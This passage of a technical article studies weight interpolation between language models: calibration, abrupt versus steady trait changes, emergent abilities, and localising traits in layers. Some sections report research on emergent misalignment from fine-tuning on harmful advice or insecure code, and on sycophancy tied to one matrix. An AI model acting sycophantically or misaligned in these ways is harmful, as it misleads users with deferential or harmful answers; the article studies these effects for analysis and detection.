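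Weakening a rotation traces a curve through weight space, so these models don't lie on a straight line. At a setting of 0.3, the model on the curved path scored 45.8% in mathematics and 48.6% on the general measure. The model on the straight line scored 43.9% on both, and its general score was lower than at either endpoint. The settings aren't perfectly comparable, because the curved path uses the square root of the setting and so has already applied about 55% of the rotation's underlying parameter at 0.3. The curved path still did better despite having moved further.

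The general score may also reflect both lost capabilities and changed traits. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, accuracy on factual questions fell from 26.4% to 2.1%, which accounts for almost two thirds of the overall drop. After orthogonal fine-tuning, accuracy was 24.7% for one size of rotation block, 2.8% for the next size up and 7.8% for the one after that. The model seems more likely to have changed how it answers than to have lost nearly all its factual knowledge at one block size and hardly any at another. For instance, it might have started reasoning at length and hit the test's limit of 1,024 tokens. If so, part of the apparent damage is a new trait, and weakening the update may have removed that trait rather than restored knowledge.

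### Accuracy and calibration peak in different places

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, followed the path from pretrained models (λ = 0) to their instruction-tuned versions (λ = 1). Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The usual measure groups answers by confidence and averages the mismatch:

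ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model gives all its answers with 90% confidence and gets 40% of them right, its expected calibration error, or ECE, is 0.5.

Instruction tuning made every model tested badly overconfident. For Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.02 to 0.53 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Accuracy fell slightly, from 42.4% to 39.8%.

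Between the endpoints, calibration got worse as the share of the instruction-tuned model grew, while the ability to follow instructions improved. In the larger models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaked at around λ = 0.4 to 0.5, more than four points above the instruction-tuned model for Gemma 3 12B and 27B. The gain over the better endpoint was smaller, because both pretrained models were more accurate than their tuned versions. The larger models had smooth curves with a single peak, but smaller models could be more erratic. These results come mainly from SLERP, but plain linear interpolation gave similar ones.

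No single λ is therefore best for everything, and measuring only one quantity would mislead readers about where the model changes. In another example, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse on a test of toxic output as Hu and colleagues moved them back towards their pretrained versions, but their scores for hazardous knowledge, a related capability, stayed about the same.

Some of these changes are smooth but uneven. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.074 at λ = 0.9 and 0.198 at λ = 1, so well over half of the final error appeared in the last tenth of the path. Testing only the endpoints and the middle would not have shown how late the increase came.

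Going beyond λ = 1 also damaged the model much sooner for instruction tuning than for writing style. When Hu and colleagues extended the instruction-tuning change, accuracy at following instructions fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2. Personality models still followed instructions normally at λ = 2. λ measures distance only relative to the gap between the endpoints, so the same value can mean very different amounts of change. Instruction tuning by a large developer probably changes a model far more than a short run on 10,000 dialogues.

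### How sharp switches produce a smooth average

The length of a model's reasoning also changes smoothly on average. In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) interpolated between QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which answers more briefly. They then used the mixtures as teachers, training models of about three billion weights on their solutions. The length of the teachers' solutions varied smoothly with λ, and so did the length of their students' solutions. The best students usually came from a teacher partway along the path. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' count of the thinking marker rises steeply on a similar path.

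But the average length can rise smoothly even if no solution is of medium length. Suppose every solution takes either 500 or 5,000 tokens. If a model writes long solutions 20%, 50% and 80% of the time at three successive values of λ, the average rises from 1,400 to 2,750 to 4,100 tokens.

The same can happen across prompts. Take again a trait that depends on an early choice between two tokens, with the model always picking the likelier one. If the gap in score between the trait's token and the other moves in a straight line from −a at λ = 0 to +b at λ = 1, it reaches zero at

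λ = a/(a + b)

A prompt that already leans towards the trait at the first endpoint has a small value of a, so it switches early. The five prompts in the table switch at different points.

| Prompt | Gap at λ = 0 | Gap at λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | −3 | +7 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C | −5 | +5 | no | no | yes | yes |
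| D | −7 | +3 | no | no | no | yes |
| E | −9 | +1 | no | no | no | no |
| Share showing the trait | 0% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Each prompt switches completely at a single value of λ, yet the share rises in a straight line. With 1,000 evenly spread prompts, the steps would be too small to see. In general, the height of the curve at λ is the share of prompts that have switched by then, so its shape shows how the switching points are distributed. If most prompts switch near the middle, the curve is flat at both ends and steep in between, like those for sentiment and humour. The average jumps only if most prompts switch at nearly the same λ.

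So an average politeness score of 0.5 could describe at least three different models. One might be polite on half of the prompts and impolite on the rest. Another might answer every prompt politely half the time and impolitely the other half. A third might always be moderately polite. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's interpolated models closely match models trained on blended data, but that comparison also uses averages, so it doesn't show which of these descriptions fits. The blended data for politeness contained only the most and least polite documents, so a model trained on it could easily learn to produce some of each.

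Researchers can tell these cases apart by sampling several responses to each prompt, and even three are useful. Suppose each response is clearly polite or clearly impolite, and half of all responses are polite. If the prompt determines which kind the model writes, the three responses to a prompt will always agree. If the model chooses at random for each response, all three will agree for only about a quarter of the prompts. If every response is moderately polite, most politeness scores will be near 0.5 instead of near 0 or 1.

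The difference matters when testing for a harmful trait. A model with a trait rate of 10% might misbehave occasionally on any prompt, or every time on a tenth of prompts. In the second case, a tester who left out those prompts would find nothing wrong, however many responses they sampled.

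## Traits that appear abruptly, and how to tell a real jump from a measured one

A smooth average can hide prompts that each switch suddenly. Conversely, a trait rate can rise sharply over a small part of the path while the model itself changes steadily. The thinking marker in mixtures of Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking is a good test case because the published figures are detailed enough to check how sudden the jump was.

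### The sweep from Instruct to Thinking

Wu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of the 30 AIME'25 problems at several values of λ and counted how many contained the token that ends the model's thinking.

| λ (share of Thinking) | Responses with the marker | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 46.6% | 76.7% | 15,097 |
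| 0.2 | 0.0% | 52.2% | 86.7% | 16,794 |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 90.0% | 12,448 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 90.0% | 11,189 |
| 0.6 | 100.0% | 71.0% | 90.0% | 12,681 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 93.3% | 17,574 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 90.0% | 22,813 |

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, the mixtures solve more of the problems at least once but almost never produce the marker. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker spreads to every response and average accuracy climbs from 55.8% to 71.0%, while the share of problems solved at least once stays at 90.0%. Accuracy rose another 9.5 points between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reasoning kept improving after the marker had stopped changing. Wu and colleagues describe everything above 0.6 as longer responses for little gain, but that is true only of the last fifth of the path.

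The stages occur at different values of λ in other models. The middle stage runs from λ = 0.5 to 0.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model in the same family, and from 0.4 to 0.8 on a path from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Llama.

Wu and colleagues write that the marker's share "abruptly rises from nearly 0 to 1", but also that interpolation gives "smooth and precise control" over it. Both descriptions fit the same curve. The rise takes up a fifth of the path, so it looks abrupt on a plot of the whole path, but a developer who can set λ to three decimal places can probably get any share in between.

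The marker also appears later than the behaviour it is supposed to track. The sample response from the λ = 0.4 mixture described earlier closed its deliberation with the wrong token, one that normally opens a request to an outside tool. The same delay appears on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The average response grew from 570 tokens at λ = 0 to 5,634 at λ = 0.4, well over half of the way to the Thinking model's 9,114, but only 4.0% of the λ = 0.4 responses had the marker. So part of the jump occurs because mixtures that already deliberate start to close their deliberation properly.

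A change in the token that closes a model's deliberation can also make a capability seem to jump. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 83.5% at λ = 0 to 68.8% at λ = 0.5, then rose to 85.9% at λ = 0.6. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to prompts that limit the length of the answer. If the test software removes the deliberation only when the expected token closes it, a merged model that uses the wrong token will have its deliberation counted as part of the answer, which then exceeds the limit. The rise at λ = 0.6 could then come largely from a switch to the expected token.

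### Testing for a steady shift

A simple test is to convert the rates to log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about +4.6 at 99%. If every equal step of λ adds the same amount to the log-odds, the rate follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. On AIME'25, the marker's log-odds were

λ = 0.4: ln(0.014/0.986) = −4.25

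λ = 0.5: ln(0.596/0.404) = +0.39

which is a rise of 4.64. The same rise again would bring the log-odds to 5.03 at λ = 0.6, and that corresponds to a rate of 1/(1 + e^(−5.03)), or 99.4%. The observed rate was 100.0%. The other two tests give similar results.

| Test | Rate at λ = 0.4 | Rate at λ = 0.5 | Rise in log-odds | Predicted rate at λ = 0.6 | Observed rate at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
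| AIME'25 | 1.4% | 59.6% | 4.6 | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| IFEval | 1.6% | 69.9% | 5.0 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0% | 66.4% | 3.9 | 98.9% | 99.7% |

A steady shift in log-odds is therefore enough to produce almost the whole jump. At the AIME'25 pace, the rate rises from 10% to 90% in less than a tenth of the path.

This doesn't prove that the shift was steady. Any two points define a line, so only the rate at λ = 0.6 tests the prediction, and rates near 100% give imprecise estimates of log-odds. The log-odds could also have jumped at λ = 0.45, which a sweep in steps of 0.1 would miss.

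On AIME'25 and GPQA-Diamond, the marker's rate also rose to its maximum slightly faster than predicted. The predicted rate of 99.4% on AIME'25 would leave about 12 of the 1,920 responses without the marker, but every response had it. This may be because of the sampling settings Wu and colleagues used. Their temperature of 0.6 divides the gaps between token scores by 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and their top-p of 0.95 keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 95% of the probability.

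When the model chooses between two tokens under these settings, a token with an original probability below about 15% never appears, and one above about 85% always does. A steady shift in probability therefore produces abrupt jumps in the measured rate at those two thresholds. Wu and colleagues varied the settings at λ = 0.4 and found that accuracy hardly changed, but they didn't report what happened to the marker. Reading the token probabilities directly would avoid the problem.

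Zhou and colleagues found that the features of a mixture are a mixture of the endpoints' features. If that holds, the gap between two token scores, which is the log-odds of choosing one token over the other, should change almost linearly as λ grows.

Work on activation steering points the same way. Steering adds a vector to a model's internal state while it runs and leaves the weights alone. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. M(z) measures how strongly the steering vector favours that token. For two tokens a and b, the rescaling cancels:

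ln(p_new(a)/p_new(b)) = ln(p(a)/p(b)) + α(M(a) − M(b))

The log-odds between the tokens therefore change in proportion to α. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say things that fit a certain persona, such as a psychopathic one. They varied both the steering strength m and the number N of example answers in the prompt, and fitted

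log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants to fit (this α is unrelated to the steering strength above). The predicted probabilities correlated with held-out measurements at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona's answers to become the likelier ones, although the change around that point looks sudden.

Steering differs from interpolation because it changes activations instead of weights. The pattern also broke down when Bigelow and colleagues steered too strongly, and the formula fitted averages better than raw data. Still, their result is a clear case of a steady change in log-odds producing an abrupt change in behaviour.

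### Finer steps and larger models

Wu and colleagues tested the larger Qwen model in steps of 0.05 along part of the path. The table gives the share of responses with the marker.

| λ | AIME'25 | IFEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.55 | 1.5% | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.6 | 48.1% | 74.3% | 90.1% |
| 0.8 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Here a steady shift in log-odds would produce a steeper rise than the one observed. Repeating the change from λ = 0.5 to 0.55 would give 84% on IFEval and 95% on GPQA-Diamond at λ = 0.6, but the observed rates were 74.3% and 90.1%. On IFEval, the log-odds rose much faster at the start. The rate at λ = 0.45 was 0.0%, which means fewer than one response in 2,000, so the log-odds rose by at least 4.6 between 0.45 and 0.5, then by 2.3 and 1.7 over the next two steps of 0.05.

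A fast start that slows down may look like a threshold, but differences between prompts can produce it too. Suppose three equal groups of prompts start at log-odds of −9, −15 and −21, and every prompt's log-odds rise by 6 from each step to the next. The average rates over four steps are 0.004%, 1.6%, 33% and 67%. The log-odds of those averages rise by 6.0, 3.4 and 1.4, even though the log-odds of each prompt rise by 6 every time.

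The prompts in these tests clearly differ. At λ = 0.55, the marker appeared in about a third of responses on IFEval and GPQA-Diamond but in only 1.5% on AIME'25. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar delay in accuracy with the same pairs of Qwen models. They sampled λ from 0.6 to 0.7 in steps of 0.01, with 20 runs at each step. For the larger pair, most of the gain on AIME'24 came between 0.60 and 0.63, and on the harder AIME'25 between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT'25, the hardest of the three, accuracy only began to improve substantially around 0.69.

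They call this a phase change and suggest that it requires "a critical threshold of parameter adjustments". But a steady improvement in reasoning would make the rise come later for harder problems, because they need more improvement, and a single threshold in the weights would not obviously do that. The rise was also spread over several steps of 0.01, so at this resolution it is steep but not a single jump.

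*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper change. The researchers mixed two 671-billion-weight DeepSeek models, the general model V3-0324 and the reasoning model R1. They made every response begin with the token that opens R1's thinking and recorded how often the mixture produced the closing token. Mixtures with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced it, while those with a smaller share generally didn't. General ability improved gradually as R1's share increased.

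If the rate rose from 10% to 90% between shares of 0.50 and 0.51, for example, the log-odds would climb about ten times as fast as in Qwen3-4B. That could still be a steady shift with a steeper slope. The two values of λ aren't directly comparable either, because the endpoints may lie much further apart in one pair than in the other.

The DeepSeek mixtures' responses also became much longer near an equal mix, so the change was not limited to punctuation. But length and the marker did not always change together. When Klagges and colleagues took R1's weights only for the routed experts, the specialised blocks that the model selects among for each token, responses were much shorter, though the marker still appeared in about the same share of them.

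### Four meanings of "abrupt"

Researchers may mean any of four things by calling a trait abrupt, and each needs its own measurement. The table applies them to the thinking marker in Qwen3-4B.

| What changes abruptly | How to check | Thinking marker in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The rate | Count responses with the trait at each λ | Abrupt: 1.4% to 100% over a fifth of the path on AIME'25 |
| The log-odds | Check whether equal steps of λ add equal amounts | Roughly steady, but few informative points |
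| The response to a single prompt | Sample each prompt many times at each λ | Abrupt: every AIME'25 problem switches within the same fifth |
| The model's internals | Record internal states at each λ | Gradual along the main direction |

The third row follows from the published totals. At λ = 0.4, 1.4% of 1,920 responses is about 27, so no problem can have had the marker in more than 27 of its 64 responses. At λ = 0.6, all 64 responses to every problem had it. Each problem therefore went from having the marker in under half of its responses to having it in all of them within a fifth of the path. We would need counts for each problem to tell whether each one switched suddenly within that stretch.

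The last row relies on Yang and colleagues' recordings, which could have missed a sudden change in some smaller direction. The text that mixtures write can also change gradually overall. *MI-Distillation* compares solutions by converting them into vectors. It reports that neighbouring values of λ gave similar solutions, while the solutions at the two endpoints were much further apart.

These kinds of abruptness don't have to occur together. A model could switch abruptly between two internal ways of computing the same answer without changing how often it gives that answer. The log-odds of a harmful behaviour could jump from −12 to −8, making it more than fifty times as common, while its rate stayed below 0.04%. A sample of a thousand responses would probably contain no examples either before or after the jump.

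### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued over a similar question about model size since before these sweeps began. Some abilities seemed absent in small language models and then appeared suddenly and unpredictably in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric created many of these jumps.

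Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, accuracy is p^L. For a ten-token answer, accuracy is 11% at p = 0.8, 35% at 0.9, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. A modest improvement per token makes an ability seem to appear suddenly, especially if the test has too few questions to distinguish low accuracy from zero.

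Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps come from how ability is measured, using arithmetic tasks and the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing harsh metrics.

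The thinking marker is a single token, so its rise can't be explained by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. That explanation fits tasks with many steps better. *M2A* (2026) reports discontinuous behaviour when an agent model is merged with a reasoning model, particularly in tasks where the merged model must alternate repeatedly between thinking and acting. A mixture that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 67%.

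*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general form of the argument. If a hidden score z rises smoothly and a test records only whether z exceeds a threshold, the recorded ability jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. According to the book, a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds when the metric, test subset and prompt are changed, and if a check of the mechanism supports it.

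Some jumps persist under a different metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models and compared their scores with their pretraining loss. On four tests, including school mathematics and a broad set of exam questions, models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The same turning point appeared on the exam questions when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. This is good evidence of a threshold, but the threshold is a bend in the curve, after which performance climbed gradually.

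*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks still show discontinuities. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the range of results by the typical change from one model to the next. If four models have results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the changes are 5, 10 and 70 points. The range is 85 and the median change is 10, so the score is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the 70-point jump at the end.

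Another test for a real jump is whether several measures jump together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in continuous measures such as word length and vocabulary, and takes this as evidence of a real reorganisation. That is more convincing than a jump in one score, but the measures aren't independent, because a small model that starts to spell whole words will change both at the same time.

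Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained hundreds of small models on addition with different random seeds and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The share that had learned it rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained visible under a continuous measure of loss, so thresholds in the metric did not cause the split.

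The same problem could affect interpolation. Wu et al., Yang et al. and Lan et al. all interpolated between the same released versions of Qwen3-4B, so their agreement is little evidence of how another pair would behave. Retraining the Thinking model with a new seed might make the marker appear at a different λ or over a wider range. Zhao et al.'s results suggest training several copies of each endpoint before treating the location or steepness of a jump as typical.

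When a trait's rate jumps but its log-odds change smoothly, the jump is weaker evidence that something equally sudden happened inside the model. The jump can still matter to users, because a model that gives harmful advice 99% of the time is very different from one that gives it 1% of the time, whatever scale the plot uses.

### Jumps during training

Reports of abrupt changes in emergent misalignment come mainly from studies of training. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in a small, controlled setting by fine-tuning a model on harmful advice with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which limits the change to a weight matrix to one output direction. They reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour and a sudden turn in the adapter's direction. Arnold and Lörch (2025) study such transitions with order parameters, which are quantities used in physics that take different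 values on the two sides of a transition, as magnetisation does when a magnet cools. For a language model, the share of misaligned responses could serve as an order parameter.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. To detect turns, they compared the adapter's weights v at step t with those five steps earlier and later:

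cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t))

The value is −1 if training moves in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if training reverses completely. Training did make the model misaligned, and the measure spiked at around step 200. But the spike didn't recur in later rounds of training or line up with the rise in misaligned responses.

This weakens the case for a general transition but doesn't disprove the original one. Rao and colleagues compare the spike from their rank-1 run with misalignment rates from a run that used rank-32 adapters throughout the model, and the two runs may have changed at different steps.

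Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, the misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on harmful advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. The same confound could affect a path between two models if one was trained on longer answers.

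Counting misaligned responses with a cutoff could also make a change look more abrupt. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment, and a coherent response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 and their average drifts from 40 to 20, the misaligned share rises from about 2% to 98%. Plotting the average score next to the share would reveal the drift.

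A trait can appear late in training without appearing suddenly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models as they learned to write insecure code over 40 training steps. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned 93% of the coding skill on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. That checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36, and for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another.

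A steady shift could produce a late onset like this. If the log-odds of a misaligned response rise evenly from −10 to 0 over 40 steps, the rate is 0.03% at step 8, 0.7% at step 20, 12% at step 32 and 50% at step 40. A tester who sampled a few hundred responses per checkpoint would see almost no misaligned ones for the first half of training and then a rapid rise.

Training also moves the weights at an uneven speed, so a trait can jump because the weights moved a long way in a few training steps. Interpolation removes this possibility, because equal increments of λ change the weights by equal amounts. Researchers could save checkpoints just before and just after a jump, then sample responses from models along the straight line between them. If the trait rises evenly along that line, fast movement of the weights may be enough to explain the jump.

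## What it means for a trait to be located in part of the weights

Interpolation changes every weight at once, so a plot of the trait rate against λ doesn't show where in the network a trait sits. To find out, researchers change only some of the weights, such as one block of layers. The results are easy to over-interpret, because changing one part of the network may produce a trait that changing another part could produce just as well, and an edit may suppress a behaviour from a part that has little to do with producing it.

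### Four tests

Given a model without the trait, a model with it, and a set S of weights, we can build a hybrid that takes the weights in S from the second model and all other weights from the first. We write r(S) for the hybrid's trait rate. The claim that the trait is located in S could then mean any of four things.

| Test | Question | S passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Does changing only S bring the trait? | r(S) is close to the second model's rate |
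| Necessity | Does changing everything except S fail to bring it? | r(everything but S) is close to the first model's rate |
| Specificity | Does little else change? | Capabilities and other traits stay about where they were |
| Size | Does S do more than a random part of equal size? | r(S) is well above r(R) for random sets R with as many weights |

A hybrid that changes only S leaves out the changes to all the other weights, so one measurement tests both whether S is sufficient for the trait and whether the other weights are necessary. If changing the late layers alone produces the trait, the early layers aren't necessary for it. The late layers may not be necessary either, because changing the early layers alone might also produce the trait.

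A part of the weights can be sufficient for a trait without being necessary for it, or the reverse. Suppose, for example, that a trait depends on one token, and changing either of two parts, X or Y, raises that token's log-odds by a fixed amount.

| Log-odds at the start | Rise from each part | Rate with neither | Rate with X only | Rate with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 12 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
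| −10 | 7 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 98.2% |

In the top row, X is sufficient but not necessary, because Y is also sufficient. In the bottom row, X is necessary but far from sufficient. X and Y work the same way in both rows, and only the size of the effect and the distance to the threshold differ.

Specificity matters because a broken model shows few traits of any kind. The GPT-2 model that stopped producing toxic text because it could no longer write at all would pass a test of necessity alone. The size test is needed because a set with 90% of the weights will bring almost any trait, whichever weights it contains.

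Even a small part that passes the sufficiency test may not be the part that produces the trait in the original model. The standard warning comes from research on facts, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). The paper used causal tracing, which garbles the model's internal state for the subject of a sentence, then restores the clean state in one place at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. Other researchers had assumed that the layers picked out by this method were the best ones to edit. But when Hase and colleagues edited various layers to replace one fact with another, the tracing results did not help predict which layer would work best.

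Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next. A later layer can therefore cancel or outweigh what an earlier layer added, so an edit can succeed even in a layer that normally has little to do with the fact being edited.

### Mixing a third of the layers at a time

Wu and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on Qwen3-4B. They mixed the Thinking version into the Instruct version at λ = 0.8 in only some of the 36 layers and kept the Instruct weights in the others. The table gives the results on AIME'25. The marker is again the token that closes the model's reasoning.

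| Layers mixed | Responses with the marker | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 0.0% | 46.6% | 15,097 |
| 0–11 | 0.0% | 42.5% | 32,151 |
| 12–23 | 10.6% | 54.7% | 20,679 |
| 24–35 | 31.2% | 51.4% | 14,987 |
| 0–23 | 48.1% | 59.1% | 18,044 |
| 12–35 | 100.0% | 69.5% | 13,159 |
| All | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 |

The last two thirds of the layers are sufficient for the marker, so the first third isn't necessary. The last third is partly necessary, since leaving it out cuts the rate to 48.1%. We can't tell whether the middle third is necessary, because Wu and colleagues didn't test mixing only the first and last thirds. They write that mixing any single third fails to produce thinking behaviour, which doesn't match the 10.6% and 31.2% they report.

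Those two figures add up to 41.8%, yet mixing both thirds gives 100.0%. One might conclude that the middle and final layers interact in some special way, but rates are the wrong thing to add. In log-odds, the middle third alone gives ln(0.106/0.894) = −2.1 and the final third alone gives ln(0.312/0.688) = −0.8. The Instruct model produced no markers in 1,920 responses, so its log-odds are probably below −7. Suppose they are −10. Then the middle third adds 7.9, the final third adds 9.2, and the two together give

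−10 + 7.9 + 9.2 = 7.1

which corresponds to a rate of 99.9%. Starting from −8 instead gives 99.4%. The parts fail to add up as percentages, but simple addition in log-odds accounts for the result.

The first third looks irrelevant when mixed alone, because it produces no markers. But adding it to the middle third raises the rate from 10.6% to 48.1%, an increase of about 2 in log-odds. If the log-odds started at −10, the same increase would bring the rate to only 0.03%, or less than one response in 1,920. The first third may therefore contribute every time, but its contribution only becomes visible when other layers have brought the model close to the tipping point.

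Alternatively, the layers may form a chain, in which the middle layers prepare something that the final layers turn into a token. The untested hybrid, which mixes the first and last thirds, could help distinguish these explanations. If the contributions add, it should have log-odds of about −0.8 + 2.1 = 1.3, or a marker in 78% of responses. If the final layers depend on the middle ones, the rate should stay much nearer to the 31.2% that the final layers reach alone. Only three of the published rates are far enough from 0% and 100% to be informative, so this experiment would be worth running before drawing conclusions about where thinking happens.

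Whichever layers one mixes, the effect is not very specific to one trait. Mixing only the first third of the layers doubled the length of the responses and lowered accuracy, but the marker did not appear. Leaving that third out had no effect on the marker but lowered accuracy by eleven points. The marker, the length and the accuracy clearly don't all depend on the same layers. The marker and the length also changed separately in the DeepSeek mixtures of Klagges and colleagues.

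Wu and colleagues have no random control, but their sweep over the whole model allows a rough estimate of one. When changes to the weights are small, their effects roughly add up, so mixing a random third of the weights at λ = 0.8 should act much like mixing all of them at about λ = 0.27. In the sweep, the marker appeared in 0.0% of responses at λ = 0.2 and 1.4% at λ = 0.4. It appeared more often than that when only the middle third (10.6%) or only the final third (31.2%) was mixed. Mixing a random two thirds would correspond to λ = 0.53, where the rate would be roughly 87% if the log-odds shift steadily with λ. The rate for layers 0–23 is well below this, and the rate for layers 12–35 is above it.

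The later layers therefore seem to carry more than their share of the marker. This localisation is fairly modest, because the smallest tested part that reliably brings the marker with it is two thirds of the network.

### Feed-forward parts and attention parts

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues looks much cleaner. They again set λ = 0.8 but left out either all the feed-forward parts or all the attention parts. Without the feed-forward parts, the marker fell from 99.95% to 0.68%. Without the attention parts, it stayed at 99.90%, but average accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%. They infer that the feed-forward parts make the model think in steps, while the attention parts supply the knowledge it needs to think correctly.

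The feed-forward parts easily pass the tests of sufficiency and necessity, but their size is a problem. In each layer of Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward matrices hold about 75 million weights and the attention matrices about 26 million, so the feed-forward parts make up 74% of the layer. By the rough rule used above, a random 74% of the weights mixed at λ = 0.8 should act like the whole model at λ = 0.59, and the remaining 26% like the whole model at λ = 0.21. The nearest points in the sweep are close to both.

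| Hybrid | Marker | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward parts mixed at λ = 0.8 | 99.9% | 71.5% |
| Whole model at λ = 0.6 | 100.0% | 71.0% |
| Attention parts mixed at λ = 0.8 | 0.7% | not stated |
| Whole model at λ = 0.2 | 0.0% | 52.2% |

The feed-forward parts do about as well as one would expect from an arbitrary three quarters of the network. Wu and colleagues attribute the nine-point loss in accuracy to the missing attention weights, but moving the whole model a shorter distance produces about the same loss.

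This result is what we would expect if the division between attention and feed-forward weights meant nothing, so it isn't evidence that they play different roles. It doesn't prove that the two kinds of weight are interchangeable either. Counting weights is a crude measure, because fine-tuning may have changed some matrices more than others, and the rule assumes that effects add. Testing a few hybrids that mix a random 74% of the weights would settle the question with little effort.

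### Sycophancy and a single matrix

A much stronger claim of localisation concerns sycophancy, the habit of deferring to a user's opinion even when it is factually wrong. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (ICML 2026), Noël examined eleven open models with one to fourteen billion weights. In ten of them, sycophancy depended on only the strongest part of one feed-forward matrix.

The strongest part comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

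W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction v in the matrix's input and adds a multiple of one direction u to the matrix's output. The number σ sets the strength of this response, and σ₁ is the largest σ. If an input h lies partly along v₁, the first piece adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ to the output, so shrinking σ₁ weakens the response and enlarging σ₁ strengthens it. Neither change needs training or examples of sycophantic text.

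Noël found that compressing the dominant direction steadily lowered how often models chose the sycophantic answer in a forced choice, and that amplifying it made models sycophantic on otherwise neutral inputs. Many kinds of damage would lower a trait's rate but few would raise it, so an edit that works in both directions is probably doing something more specific than breaking the model.

It still has a cost. Strong compression affected capabilities in a nonlinear way, which means that a dose twice as large could do far more than twice the damage. Noël sets a limit on the dose α:

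|α| ≪ 1/SNR

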